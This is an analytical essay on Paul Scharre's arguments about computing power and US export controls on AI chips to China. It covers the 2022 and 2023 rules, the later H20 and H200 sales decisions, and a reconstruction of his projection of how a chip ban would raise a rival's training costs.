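# Paul Scharre on computing power, semiconductors and US chip export controls on China

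## Why Scharre singles out computing power, and what the October 2022 rules did

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the most advanced chips for artificial intelligence (AI) and the machines used to make them. Paul Scharre has written about these export controls almost from the start. He is executive vice president of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank that takes no institutional positions, so his views are his own. A former Army Ranger, he worked in the Office of the Secretary of Defense under presidents Bush and Obama and led the group that drafted the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapon systems.

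Scharre's second book, *Four Battlegrounds: Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, appeared in February 2023. It treats AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity that could change what makes a country powerful, as industrialization did when coal and steel became measures of national strength. He calls this a hypothesis. According to CNAS's *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), the think tank's summary of the book, the four elements that define the struggle over AI are data, computing power, talent and institutions.

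### Why compute differs from data, talent and institutions

"Compute" is the computing power used to train or run an AI model. Training means adjusting a model as it processes large amounts of data until it captures the patterns in that data. For the biggest models, this takes thousands of specialized chips and weeks or months. Researchers have found that performance improves quite predictably as they increase the size of the model, the amount of data and the compute. Scharre (2024), in *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation*, reports that the compute used to train state-of-the-art models grew ten billionfold between 2010 and 2022. Leaked details suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, on about 25,000 chips.

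Scharre's case for singling out computing power depends on which inputs to AI a government can keep from a rival, not only on which ones matter. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Artificial Intelligence and Great Power Competition, With Paul Scharre*, a podcast interview from the time of the book's release, he names three technical inputs to machine learning: data, computing hardware and algorithms. Algorithms are very hard to control, and AI techniques spread so fast that Chinese labs were in many cases only months behind American ones. Any lasting technical advantage therefore has to come from data or hardware.

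Scharre doubts the common claim that China has an advantage in data because it has more people and fewer scruples about privacy. The relevant number is how many users a company has, and in early 2023 Facebook and YouTube each had more than 2 billion worldwide, compared with 1.2 billion for the Chinese app WeChat. Data also isn't interchangeable the way oil is. A large collection of images of Chinese faces is of little use for training a system to recognize other faces, and of no use for training one to fly a fighter jet.

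The United States does have an advantage in talent, but it comes from attracting people. Scharre says that more than half of China's top computer science undergraduates go there for graduate school, and that 90 percent of those who take a doctorate stay. The United States keeps this advantage by continuing to admit these students, and he thinks that shutting them out would be one of the biggest mistakes it could make. Institutions, meaning the organizations that turn technology into something useful, are even harder for an outsider to influence. Before the Second World War, Britain had the same aircraft technology as the United States and Japan, but it fell behind in carrier aviation because of squabbles inside its own military.

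Chips, by contrast, are physical goods. Scharre (2024), in *Regulating AI Is Easier Than You Think*, compares them to the weapons-grade uranium and plutonium that governments control to slow the spread of nuclear weapons. Developers need tens of thousands of advanced chips, which are difficult to make, and only a handful of countries have the technology to make them.

In a *Book review* on the forum LessWrong, a critic asks whether "resources" would describe Scharre's four elements better than "battlegrounds". The complaint seems fair for data and institutions. "Battleground" fits compute better than it fits the other elements, because one country can cut another off from compute. Whether it can do so for long depends on the supply chain.

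### How an AI chip comes into being

The chain begins with design. Most of the chips at issue are graphics processing units (GPUs), which companies first built to draw images but which also suit the repetitive arithmetic of machine learning. The American company Nvidia designs the most important ones here. Its engineers use specialized design software, and *Reimagining Democracy's Defense* (Siddarth, 2023), a review of Scharre's book, notes that American firms dominate that field.

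Turning a design into a chip requires a factory full of extremely precise machines. Some deposit films of metal a few atoms or nanometers thick, while lithography machines print the circuit pattern with light. The lithography machines for the most advanced chips use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes them. Scharre says the United States, Japan and the Netherlands together hold 90 percent of the world market for all types of chipmaking equipment. In the Council on Foreign Relations interview, he concludes that China will struggle to catch up in chip production if the three governments act together, but could get around the barrier if they do not.

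The last stage is fabrication, where the United States is weak. Nvidia relies on a foundry, a company that manufactures chips to other firms' designs, and the dominant foundry is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). Scharre says that Taiwan makes 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips. In *Washington, Taipei, and Beijing*, Schell, Diamond and Ellis attribute more than 90 percent of the leading-edge supply to TSMC alone, and mention that it was opening a plant in Arizona. By September 2024 Scharre was making the stronger claim that the chips for the most advanced AI models came only from Taiwan.

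Scharre has called Taiwan the Saudi Arabia of compute, a comparison that conveys both the island's importance to the AI economy and the danger, because the Chinese Communist Party has pledged to absorb Taiwan, by force if necessary. China depends heavily on imported chips and buys more than $400 billion worth a year, though that figure covers chips of every kind and is a poor measure of its AI chip imports. American AI companies also depend on Taiwanese factories. Scharre wants to build a hub of leading-edge manufacturing in the United States, and he welcomed the $52 billion for the semiconductor industry in the CHIPS and Science Act. He thinks the country needs companies at the chokepoints, the stages where so few suppliers exist that whoever controls them can cut others off, but doesn't have to compete in every type of chip.

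### How an American rule binds a Taiwanese factory

Export controls ordinarily apply to goods that leave the country. Such controls would accomplish little here, because an Nvidia chip can go from a factory in Taiwan to a customer in China without entering the United States. The foreign direct product rule closes this gap by extending American export controls to goods made abroad with American technology. The United States had already used its hold on the supply chain against the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei.

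For AI chips, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) sets out the conditions. The Bureau is the part of the Commerce Department that administers export controls. A foreign-made chip falls under its authority if three things are true:

- The chip is powerful enough to meet the thresholds in the rule.
- It is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or it comes from a plant that is itself such a product, or from a plant with a major component that is.
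- The seller knows that the chip, or a device containing it, is going to China.

When a Chinese firm designs a powerful AI chip and orders it from TSMC, TSMC needs an American license to deliver it if the relevant machines in its plant embody the specified American technology. This applies even though no American company designed, made or bought the chip. Lawfare's *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls* (2022) describes the effect as a ban on all leading-edge foreign-made GPUs, because even partial use of American production equipment is enough to trigger the rule. To help companies along the supply chain work out whether an item is covered, the Bureau supplied a model certificate that one firm can sign for the next, but it warned that the certificate alone is not due diligence.

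The Bureau applied broader controls to 28 Chinese organizations already on its Entity List, a register of foreign parties that face extra license requirements. They include national supercomputing centers, the National University of Defense Technology and AI companies such as SenseTime, Megvii and iFlytek. The Bureau reasoned that manufacturers outside the United States use American technology to make many supercomputer parts, so conventional controls would do little to limit the American contribution.

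This works only as long as foreign factories need American tools. Scharre points out that the controls give manufacturers a reason to replace the American components in their plants so they can keep selling to China.

### The rules of October 7, 2022

The Bureau justified the controls by saying that China was using advanced computing to design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, speed up military decisions and run surveillance without regard for human rights. It also pointed to China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which makes it hard for an exporter to tell a civilian customer from a military one. The chip controls therefore cover the whole country rather than only a list of army suppliers.

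A chip needed a license if it met two conditions together. One was processing performance. The Bureau took the number of trillions of operations the chip can perform each second (TOPS), multiplied it by the number of bits in each operation, and set the line at 4,800:

bit length × TOPS ≥ 4,800

A chip reaches that threshold at 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, or 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. The rule multiplies speed by bit length and, if a chip supports several precisions, counts the highest product. This stops a designer from getting under the threshold by quoting speed at whichever precision looks slowest.

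The other condition was that a chip could exchange data with other chips, not counting ordinary working memory, at a combined 600 gigabytes per second or more. Link speed matters because no single chip can train a large model. Developers split the work among thousands of chips, which have to keep passing results to one another, and slow links leave fast processors idle. The two thresholds together targeted chips suited to large training runs, but they did not cover chips with slower links, however fast those chips could calculate.

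The Bureau would review most license applications for chips above both lines under a "presumption of denial", which in practice is close to a ban. A separate provision covered less powerful chips if the exporter knew they were going into a Chinese supercomputer. The Bureau defined a supercomputer as a system with at least 100 petaflops (100 quadrillion operations a second) at double precision, or 200 at single precision, within 41,600 cubic feet.

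The equipment controls had a longer horizon. They were meant to keep China from making its own substitutes. The Bureau added a list of deposition machines to its controls, and it also required a license for any item under its authority, however mundane, if the exporter knew it would help make chips at a Chinese plant that produces any of the following:

- logic chips at the 16/14-nanometer generation or below, or with non-planar transistors;
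- NAND memory, the type used for storage, with 128 layers or more;
- DRAM, the type used for working memory, at 18 nanometers half-pitch or less.

Another clause covered items for building chipmaking equipment inside China. Plants in China owned by companies headquartered in the United States or certain partner countries got more lenient treatment, with case-by-case review of their applications.

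The Bureau had no authority over some foreign-made machines, so it restricted the people and companies that handled them. "U.S. persons", a category that includes American citizens, permanent residents and companies, now needed a license to ship such items to an advanced Chinese plant, arrange the shipment, or service the equipment once it was there. The rule covered, for example, an American engineer who maintained a wholly foreign machine at one of these plants. These limits took effect on October 12, five days after the equipment list and nine days before the chip thresholds.

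The Bureau expected about 1,600 extra license applications a year from the chip controls and 50 from the new equipment list. These numbers are a poor measure of importance. In the Council on Foreign Relations interview, Scharre calls the limits on tools and software the "linchpin" of the whole effort and voices some concerns about the restrictions on chips. The equipment controls were also more vulnerable at first because the United States had acted alone, but Japan and the Netherlands later adopted similar restrictions.

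### The A800, the H800 and the October 2023 update

Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, exceeded the limits in the rules, as did its successor, the H100. Developers had already used the A100 to train several milestone models. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of the two chips with slower links, which it could legally sell to China. Scharre wrote in March 2024 that Chinese firms had bought about 100,000 of them. That is four times the number of chips that reportedly trained GPT-4, although the Chinese total covers two types of chip and more than one firm. He noted that the slower links made large training runs less efficient. He judged the immediate effect of the controls on Chinese AI to be "likely marginal", partly because Chinese firms could still buy these chips and partly because some A100s had reached China before the rules took effect.

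The Commerce Department closed this loophole a year later. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), announced on October 17 and effective November 16, dropped link speed as a test. Any chip at or above the old performance threshold of 4,800 now needed a license regardless of link speed, including the previously exempt A800 and H800.

Dropping the link test alone would have left another workaround. As the law firm Baker McKenzie explains, a buyer could combine several smaller chips to match the total power of one restricted chip. The Bureau therefore added a measure of "performance density", which is processing performance divided by chip area. A small chip with a high performance density can now fall under the controls even if its total processing performance is well below 4,800. The density threshold for the strictest tier is 5.92.

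The Bureau of Industry and Security also created a second, lower tier for chips that it considered weaker but still useful for training military AI. According to Export Compliance Daily, this tier covers chips with performance from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or performance of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92. For some of these chips, the Bureau let exporters send a notification instead of a full license application. The government then has 25 days to decide whether the sale may go ahead or needs a license. Certain high-end gaming chips stayed outside the controls.

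In Henshall's 2023 article *What to Know About the U.S. Curbs on AI Chip Exports to China*, Scharre took the update as a sign that the administration wanted an approach "flexible and adaptable to how the industry responds". He said Chinese and American companies would keep adapting to the new rules and finding ways to make money.

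## The argument from leverage, and how Scharre's position developed

Three months after the rules of October 2022, Scharre came out against their central feature, the ban on selling advanced AI chips to anyone in China. In Foreign Policy's *Decoupling Wastes U.S. Leverage on China* (2023), he called the policy "a mistake" that would harm American security. He agreed that the power to cut China off from chips was worth having, but thought the Biden administration was giving it up when it would be worth far more later. He returned to the case that year in the magazine TIME, in *To Stay Ahead of China in AI*. Together the two articles make an argument with five premises:

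1. The most advanced AI needs more and more computing power, so the ability to deny a rival advanced chips becomes more valuable every year. Scharre describes this growth as exponential.
2. A cut-off works against a buyer that depends on the supplier. The United States crippled Huawei's global 5G business in 2020 because Huawei relied on chips that other companies made with American technology.
3. A ban on the whole country gives up this power. Chinese data centers turn to domestic suppliers, which they now see as more reliable, and China's drive for chip independence speeds up.
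4. The ban rewards foreign companies for designing American technology out of their products. China imports over $400 billion worth of chips a year, and a company that no longer uses American technology can sell there without asking Washington.
5. The ban grows by itself. Chips improve while the threshold stays the same, so a rule that is narrow at first catches more of the market over time.

Scharre concluded that the United States should keep selling to Chinese commercial companies and refuse sales for military use or human rights abuses. The country could then still cut China off more broadly when necessary.

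The harm a cut-off can do depends on how many advanced chips China needs and how many of them it can't make itself. Scharre expects the need to keep growing, and he thinks sales slow China's progress toward supplying itself. If he is right about both, the United States gains leverage by waiting. But if chips are becoming more valuable, each chip sold in the meantime also does more for Chinese AI. The TIME article doesn't say what event would justify the broader cut-off, so it is hard to judge how long the United States should keep selling chips despite that benefit to China.

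### The Huawei precedent and the size of the market

According to Asia Times' *Washington's China policy has lost its wei* (2020), the Commerce Department ruled in May 2020 that contract chipmakers anywhere in the world needed its approval to use American equipment to make chips designed by HiSilicon, Huawei's chip subsidiary, for Huawei products. The rule cut Huawei off from the factories that made its chips, though it could still design them.

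The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman have a general theory of this kind of power, in which a country that controls key points in global networks can put pressure on those who depend on them. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a study of the lessons of Cold War export controls, applies the theory to China's reliance on imported chip technology, but asks whether this leverage is as strong as its advocates claim.

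Huawei was one customer, so its suppliers could drop it and keep the rest of the Chinese market. They had little reason to rebuild their factories without American parts. A national ban gives them a stronger reason, as Scharre says. The cut-off seriously damaged Huawei for about three years, but in August 2023 the company got around it with the Mate 60 Pro, a 5G phone with an advanced chip made in China. This complicates the precedent and supports Scharre's point that leverage weakens with use. Chinese companies had also seen the threat carried out against Huawei before the 2022 rules, and any of them could reasonably expect to be next.

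Because the $400 billion covers all kinds of chips, it overstates what a foreign manufacturer stood to gain by removing American technology. Scharre accepts that the controls were narrow at first, so much of this premise depends on his prediction that they would cover more chips over time if the threshold stayed fixed. The performance of Nvidia's chips supports that prediction. The A100, from 2020, performs 624 trillion 8-bit operations a second and scores 4,992 under the formula in the 2022 rules, just above the limit of 4,800. The H100, released two years later, scores about 15,800. But governments can change their thresholds, and in January 2026 Washington opened a path for sales of the H200, which calculates about as fast as the H100.

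### Selling the chips while withholding the machines

Scharre did not extend his objection to chipmaking equipment. In the Council on Foreign Relations interview, he calls the restriction on tools for Chinese chip production "a good one". The TIME article mentions both kinds of control when it warns that Washington risks going too far, but its detailed objections are to the chip ban.

The two positions fit together. China will keep buying foreign chips as long as it can't make comparable ones, and it can't make them without the machines. Withholding the machines therefore helps preserve the dependence that Scharre wants to use.

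The equipment controls can also drive American technology out of the supply chain. Levitz (2022), in *Biden's New Cold War Against China Could Backfire*, cites Scharre's warning that leading equipment makers could find alternatives to American components if they had enough reason to. ASML's best machines contained American parts at the time. The danger shrank once Japan and the Netherlands adopted their own restrictions, because exporting a Dutch machine without American parts would still require Dutch permission.

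*The End of Export Controls*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, makes the same distinction between equipment controls and chip controls. It credits the equipment controls with setting China back years and blames the chip controls for speeding up China's efforts to build its own industry. But it differs from Scharre on why the chip controls are wrong. It dismisses the fear of China using advanced chips for AI as a misunderstanding of the technology, whereas Scharre wants to preserve the power to deny China chips because he thinks they matter so much.

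Other critics of the 2022 rules wanted to fix them by bringing in allies. War on the Rocks' *How to Win Friends and Choke China's Chip Supply* (2023), which CNAS republished a week before Scharre's Foreign Policy article, called the controls "a risky gamble" because the United States had imposed them alone. It recommended working with other producer countries on the most important chokepoints and on the technologies that foreign suppliers could most easily replace.

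### Can Washington sell to companies and refuse the army?

Scharre's alternative requires exporters to tell commercial buyers from military ones. His colleagues Janet Egan and James Sanders explain why this is so difficult in CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), which examines a licensing rule built on much the same distinction. Exporters must certify that prohibited users won't get access to the chips, but once the chips are in China, their owner can pass them to someone else or keep them and rent out their computing power over the internet. The rule calls for Chinese cloud companies to screen and report their customers, but Chinese law obliges those companies to assist the military and security services.

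Much of the Chinese military's AI also comes from ordinary companies. Egan and Sanders cite a study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology of organizations that had won several AI contracts from the People's Liberation Army. Nearly three-quarters were civilian firms that reported no state ownership. Chips that report their location would help catch some diversion, but location doesn't reveal what a chip is computing. Egan told TaiwanPlus, in *Selling H200s to China Erodes Main U.S. Advantage* (2026), that preventing military use is "virtually impossible".

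This is a serious problem for Scharre's proposal as a way to keep American chips out of Chinese weapons, but it weakens the argument about leverage less. One could accept that some chips will reach the army and still think the sales worthwhile if they keep the whole country dependent on American chips. A total ban leaks too, and an army that needs only a few thousand chips may be able to smuggle them in. The case for the strategy then rests on the dependence it creates.

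### Does selling chips create dependence?

Egan doubts that it does. In CNAS's *Selling AI Chips Won't Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology* (2025), she grants that CUDA, the software programmers use to run calculations on Nvidia's chips, ties customers to the company. Nvidia has refined CUDA for nearly two decades, and companies that build their systems on it have to do a lot of work to switch. But Egan compares a chip to a generator. The manufacturer can refuse to sell another one, but it can't control the one already running, and the owner can gradually replace it with other machines. Because Beijing has a well-funded plan to make its own chips, she expects sales to speed up Chinese AI without slowing that plan.

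Her best evidence comes from American companies. Google DeepMind used Nvidia chips for its early breakthroughs and now trains its Gemini models on Google's own chips. Anthropic moved most of its computing from Nvidia to other hardware, mainly Amazon's. Both companies switched without political pressure, so Chinese companies that face such pressure should be able to switch too.

These examples show that companies can stop relying on Nvidia's software, but they are weaker evidence about the dependence Scharre described. Google and Amazon have their chips made at TSMC, whose factories use American technology, so they still rely on a supply chain that Washington controls. Scharre wanted China to keep buying foreign chips built with American technology, whoever designed them. To end that dependence, China needs factories that can make advanced chips in large numbers, which is much harder than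 rewriting software.

Egan's comparison with a generator is harder to answer. A later cut-off would stop new deliveries but leave China with the chips it had already bought. The threat of a cut-off is strongest if chips go out of date quickly and weakest if older ones are good enough for what China most wants to do.

The choice also depends on how soon the most important advances in AI will come. The International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE) considers two cases. If they come soon, denying chips limits how much advanced AI China can run, even if Chinese companies can copy the models. If they take ten years or more, China will probably have its own chip industry by then, and the controls will mainly have cost American companies revenue. In February 2026, Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* used the slower timetable to defend looser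 controls, arguing that AI progress had plateaued. Progress during the rest of 2026 has made that premise outdated. Faster progress weakens the case for waiting, because a threat held in reserve is of little use if the decisive period passes before anyone carries it out.

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, estimates how many times more computing power is installed in the United States than is available to Chinese companies, including what they rent abroad, under two policy scenarios. In one, Washington makes deals that let Chinese companies rent American computing power through large American cloud providers. In the other, Washington cancels the H200 licenses and cracks down on smuggling and rented computing power.

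| US policy | Gap in 2030 if China's chip production grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Deals with China | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict controls | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict controls leave the United States further ahead in both columns, but their advantage is much smaller if Chinese production grows quickly. Scharre argues that the choice of policy helps determine which column applies. If strict controls cause the rapid growth and sales would have prevented it, the US lead is 5 times under either policy, and strict controls offer no advantage.

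### What the H20 and H200 reversals reveal

Between 2025 and 2026, the US government came close to trying Scharre's alternative. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales to China of the H20, a weakened chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the export rules. That summer it allowed sales again in return for 15 percent of the revenue. In December, Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking 25 percent, as the Atlantic Council's *Why exporting advanced chips to China endangers US AI leadership* recounts. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) cites an estimate that the H200 is six times as powerful as the H20.

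Officials gave reasons that partly resembled Scharre's. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted to the American technology stack" (Fortune, 2025). But Lutnick was talking about keeping customers, whereas Scharre wanted the US to be able to cut them off. A person familiar with the H200 decision gave another reason in Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei's AI Gains* (2025), saying that Trump judged the sale less risky because Huawei already offered systems with comparable performance. If so, the sale could not create much leverage either, because losing access to the H200 would do little harm to buyers who had a good substitute.

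The January 2026 rule capped sales of each chip to China at half the number sold in the United States. CNAS's analysis puts that limit at almost 900,000 H200s or their equivalent. That was more than twice what China's own factories were expected to produce that year.

China then restricted the imports itself. Customs officials told shipping agents that H200s were not permitted to enter, and the government told technology companies to buy them only when necessary. CSIS's *Export Controls* says Beijing later let a handful of firms import some, while using informal guidance to steer buyers toward Chinese chips. Tang and Tran describe reports that Beijing approved some purchases only if buyers also bought a minimum share of domestic chips, under a "70:30" ratio. They expect the H200 to be a stopgap while Chinese production grows.

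Li (2026) still described H200 deliveries to China as negligible in July 2026, in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*. The first H200s arrived in August under case-by-case Chinese import licenses, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. The buyers' American licenses reportedly covered up to 100,000 chips each, but most of those had to stay outside mainland China.

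On November 17, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company had sold $2.4 billion worth of the chips in the latest quarter and had stopped shipping them (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). Kress didn't explain why or say whether the halt was permanent.

These events weaken the case for reopening sales to restore China's dependence. Chinese companies wanted the chips, but their government limited how many they could have. Scharre focuses mostly on what companies will do when they can buy good foreign chips, and less on what happens when a government stops them from buying.

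But this is a poor test of what he proposed in January 2023, because China had lived under the controls for three years by the time Washington offered the H200. Beijing may have refused to become dependent because it always meant to supply itself, or because the controls had taught it not to rely on American suppliers. There is evidence for both. China set up its national chip investment fund in 2014, long before the controls, and launched the fund's largest round in 2024, after they began. ITIF's *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025) argues that Beijing wants its companies to buy domestic chips even if they are worse, and that the American ban had been helping it achieve this. ETO's *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, an analysis of the Chinese debate over the H200, instead stresses China's experience with the controls. The sudden halt to H20 sales in April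 2025 exposed companies that had built their systems around that chip, and became the clearest proof that Washington could quickly withdraw access.

The H20 episode also points to a difficulty in Scharre's strategy. He wanted China to rely on a supplier that openly reserved the right to cut it off. The cut-off of Huawei had already made that threat credible in 2020, giving China a reason to prepare. Uninterrupted sales after 2022 would probably have slowed those preparations, since Chinese companies preferred Nvidia's chips and bought the weaker A800 and H800 in large numbers while they could. It is unknown whether this would have slowed China enough to leave Washington with much leverage by 2026.

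### From selling chips to governing them

Scharre's tone had changed by October 17, 2023, when the Bureau of Industry and Security tightened the chip rules. In expert reactions published that day (CNAS, 2023), he described "a difficult balancing act" between restricting China's access where possible and not giving global companies a reason to remove American technology from their supply chains. He still worried about losing leverage, but he no longer called the policy a mistake, and he said that keeping an American edge in advanced chips was "absolutely essential". His colleague Vivek Chilukuri was more doubtful about what any controls could achieve. He compared China's pursuit of advanced chips to North Korea's pursuit of a nuclear weapon, and said the real question was how long the United States could slow China down.

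By September 2024, Scharre was proposing in TIME that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands lead a worldwide system under which advanced chips could go only to countries that regulate computing hardware. Those countries would have to track the chips, know who was using them, and make sure that companies trained and ran AI safely. Only authorized data center operators could acquire large numbers of chips, and only licensed companies could use them to train the most powerful models.

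His model was nuclear non-proliferation. He noted that 32 countries operate nuclear power plants but only nine have nuclear weapons. He also wanted the system to spread the benefits of AI, through public computing services for researchers and an international facility modeled on CERN, the European physics laboratory.

The 2024 proposal would still attach conditions to chip sales. In 2023 a sale depended on who the customer was, but under the later plan it would depend on whether the customer's country supervises the chips after they arrive. This partly answers Egan and Sanders, whose main complaint is that nobody can check what happens to chips inside China. The plan would work there only if Beijing agreed to such checks and carried them out honestly. The nuclear comparison is also imperfect, because inspectors can measure how enriched a sample of uranium is, while the same chip can train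 a shopping assistant or a weapon system.

Scharre doesn't say whether China could qualify. He lists the American ban on selling China advanced chips among the steps governments have already taken. He proposes to build on those steps and says the same tools could keep powerful AI from "adversary nations". He doesn't repeat his warning that the ban wastes leverage.

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy advanced chips with few restrictions, most other countries faced limits on how many they could import, and China and other countries under American arms embargoes remained cut off. Companies that met security requirements were exempt from some of the limits. Like Scharre's plan, the rule used access to chips as a tool of worldwide policy, but a country's group depended largely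 on its relations with Washington. The Trump administration repealed the rule in May 2025.

Scharre discussed the rule and the prospects for a global system of control in a January podcast from CNAS, *Biden's Big Bet to Control AI Diffusion with Paul Scharre* (2025). The show notes recommend his 2023 Foreign Policy article and his 2024 proposal. He appears to have made no public statement since then about the H20, the H200 or Nvidia's sales to China, nor does he appear to have withdrawn his 2023 objection to the chip ban. Neither Egan's opposition to the H200 sales nor the administration's case for them can therefore be attributed to him.

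## The projection: what a chip ban adds to a rival's training costs

In 2023 Scharre argued that the power to deny China chips was growing, but he didn't say how much damage a cut-off would do. His March 2024 report projected that if a developer could never buy better chips than those of 2020, its costs to train a leading AI model would be about ten times higher by 2027, but it would fall only two to three years behind.

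He reached these numbers by extending past trends, and he calls them projections, not predictions. Most of the trends come from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps databases of AI models and chips.

### From past trends to future costs

A developer can get more compute by spending more money or by buying chips that do more work per dollar. Scharre writes this as a product:

growth in compute = growth in spending × growth in chip performance per dollar

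Better algorithms also get more out of each operation. Algorithmic efficiency describes how little compute a developer needs to reach a given level of performance. Multiplying it by compute gives "effective compute":

growth in effective compute = growth in compute × growth in algorithmic efficiency

Scharre used three measured trends:

- The compute used to train the largest models doubles every 7.0 months.
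- Chip performance per dollar doubles every 2.1 years.
- The algorithmic efficiency of large language models doubles every 8.4 months.

Developers rarely publish what they spend, so Scharre had to infer the growth in costs. Compute was growing about 3.3-fold a year and chip performance per dollar about 1.4-fold. Spending must therefore have grown about 2.4-fold a year, doubling every 9.7 months.

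Scharre starts with GPT-4, which OpenAI finished training in 2022. Epoch put the cost of the final training run at $50 million and its compute at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Halving the starting cost only halves every later figure, but errors in the growth rate compound. Scharre's central projection for a training run in 2030 is $50 billion, but his 95 percent range for the growth rate gives costs from $7 billion to $450 billion.

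He didn't expect costs to keep growing this fast. He thought the largest companies could spend tens of billions of dollars a year on training, a limit that the trend would reach in the late 2020s. In an alternative version, the doubling time for costs lengthens by 1.5 months each year, so a frontier run in 2027 costs $1.2 billion instead of $3.6 billion.

### The cost penalty

Scharre uses the term "hardware-restricted actor" for a developer that can't get better chips. He keeps this developer's chips at the level of 2020, when Nvidia released the A100. He assumes the controls work perfectly, so the developer gets no better chips from smugglers, cloud companies or Chinese factories. He also assumes it can make up for old chips by buying more of them and running them longer, and he ignores the engineering problems this would cause.

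The cost penalty then depends only on how much chips have improved since 2020. Scharre doesn't print a formula, but one can be reconstructed from his inputs:

cost penalty in year t = 2^((t − 2020) / 2.1)

| Year | Frontier run with the newest chips | Cost penalty | Same run with 2020 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $50 million | 1.9 times | $100 million |
| 2024 | $280 million | 3.7 times | $1 billion |
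| 2025 | $650 million | 5 times | $3.4 billion |
| 2026 | $1.5 billion | 7 times | $11 billion |
| 2027 | $3.6 billion | 10 times | $37 billion |
| 2029 | $20 billion | 20 times | $390 billion |

The results agree with the figures Scharre published for 2022, 2024, 2025 and 2026, and with his tenfold penalty for 2027. The captions on two of his charts date the freeze to 2022 instead of 2020. That seems to be a mistake, because a 2022 freeze would mean no penalty in 2022, but he reports a twofold one.

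Scharre calls his estimate an upper bound because Chinese chipmakers could narrow the gap. They have made some progress, although a Huawei data center running on its own chips has only 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Based on statements by American officials, he also assumed that the threshold for banned chips would stay fixed, which the decision to allow H200 sales proved wrong. If Chinese developers could freely buy chips as good as those of 2022, the penalty in 2026 would be about 4 instead of 7.

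In another respect the estimate is too low, because a rival may not be able to buy enough old chips or make them work together, even if it has the money. By a rough calculation, a six-month training run at the projected 2026 frontier would take about 1.2 million chips like the A100, if each ran at 40 percent of its top speed. That is about twelve times the number of A800s and H800s that Chinese firms had bought. A longer run would need fewer chips, but Epoch AI finds economic reasons to keep training runs under about nine months.

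Scharre earlier advised continuing to sell chips and saving the cut-off for later. Under the formula, a cut-off saved for an emergency would work slowly because the penalty grows only as better chips come out. It would take about two years to double a rival's costs and seven years to raise them tenfold. A real cut-off could work faster if it also stopped deliveries of older chips, which the rival can buy without limit under the formula.

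### How long algorithms take to make up the difference

Few developers would pay $11 billion for a model that costs a competitor $1.5 billion. Scharre thinks a restricted developer would more likely wait until better algorithms made the same capabilities affordable. Algorithmic efficiency doubles every 0.7 years and chip performance per dollar every 2.1 years, so one year of better algorithms makes up for three years of missed chip progress. This gives a second reconstructed formula:

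delay for a frontier model of year t = (t − 2020) × 0.7 / 2.1 = (t − 2020) / 3

The delay is two years for a 2026 frontier model and three years for a 2029 one, which matches Scharre's finding. In the 2026 case, two years of algorithmic progress cut the rival's cost about sevenfold, from $11 billion to the $1.5 billion the leading developer originally paid.

The delay keeps growing as long as the ban lasts and chips keep improving. Scharre also considers a future in which transistors approach the size of an atom and chips stop improving around 2031. The cost penalty would then level off at about 38 times and the delay at a little under four years.

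The estimate is sensitive to how fast algorithms improve. Scharre gives a 95 percent range of 5.3 to 13 months for the doubling time, which puts the delay for a 2026 model between 15 months and three years.

How far the rival falls behind also depends on its budget. The two-year figure is the time until the rival can match the 2026 model for the price the leader paid. With the projection's inputs unchanged, a rival that spent as much as the leader every year would be about 11 months behind in 2026, while one with a tenth of the leader's budget would be about two years behind.

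Two of Scharre's examples don't follow from his inputs. He writes that the 2026 model, which would at first cost the restricted developer over $10 billion, would cost about $50 million by 2030, and he attributes the entire fall to algorithms. But if algorithmic efficiency doubles every 8.4 months, four years of progress would cut the cost only 52-fold, to roughly $200 million. He makes the same mistake with a 2028 model, whose cost he projects will fall 200-fold in four years, from $120 billion to $600 million.

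Both of Scharre's figures fit if chips also improve. Four years of chip progress cut costs another 3.7-fold, for a total reduction of almost 200-fold. But the restricted developer can't buy those chips. The appendices list the same growth rates and don't explain the difference, so Scharre probably applied the combined rate by accident.

The error underestimates how long old capabilities take to become cheap. With algorithmic improvements alone, the cost of the 2026 model would take about five and a half years to fall to $50 million. The two-to-three-year delay still holds, because it depends only on how long those improvements take to offset the penalty.

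### Experiments, reinforcement learning and users

Scharre's projection covers only the final training run. He notes that earlier runs and experiments may have brought the total for GPT-4 to around $100 million, twice the cost of the final run. Later evidence suggests that earlier runs and experiments take a larger share than that. Epoch AI finds that final runs account for a minority of research and development compute at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*.

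Developers run these experiments to avoid wasting money on a bad design. Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas says in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that a lab wants to be sure of its algorithm before it commits to a large run.

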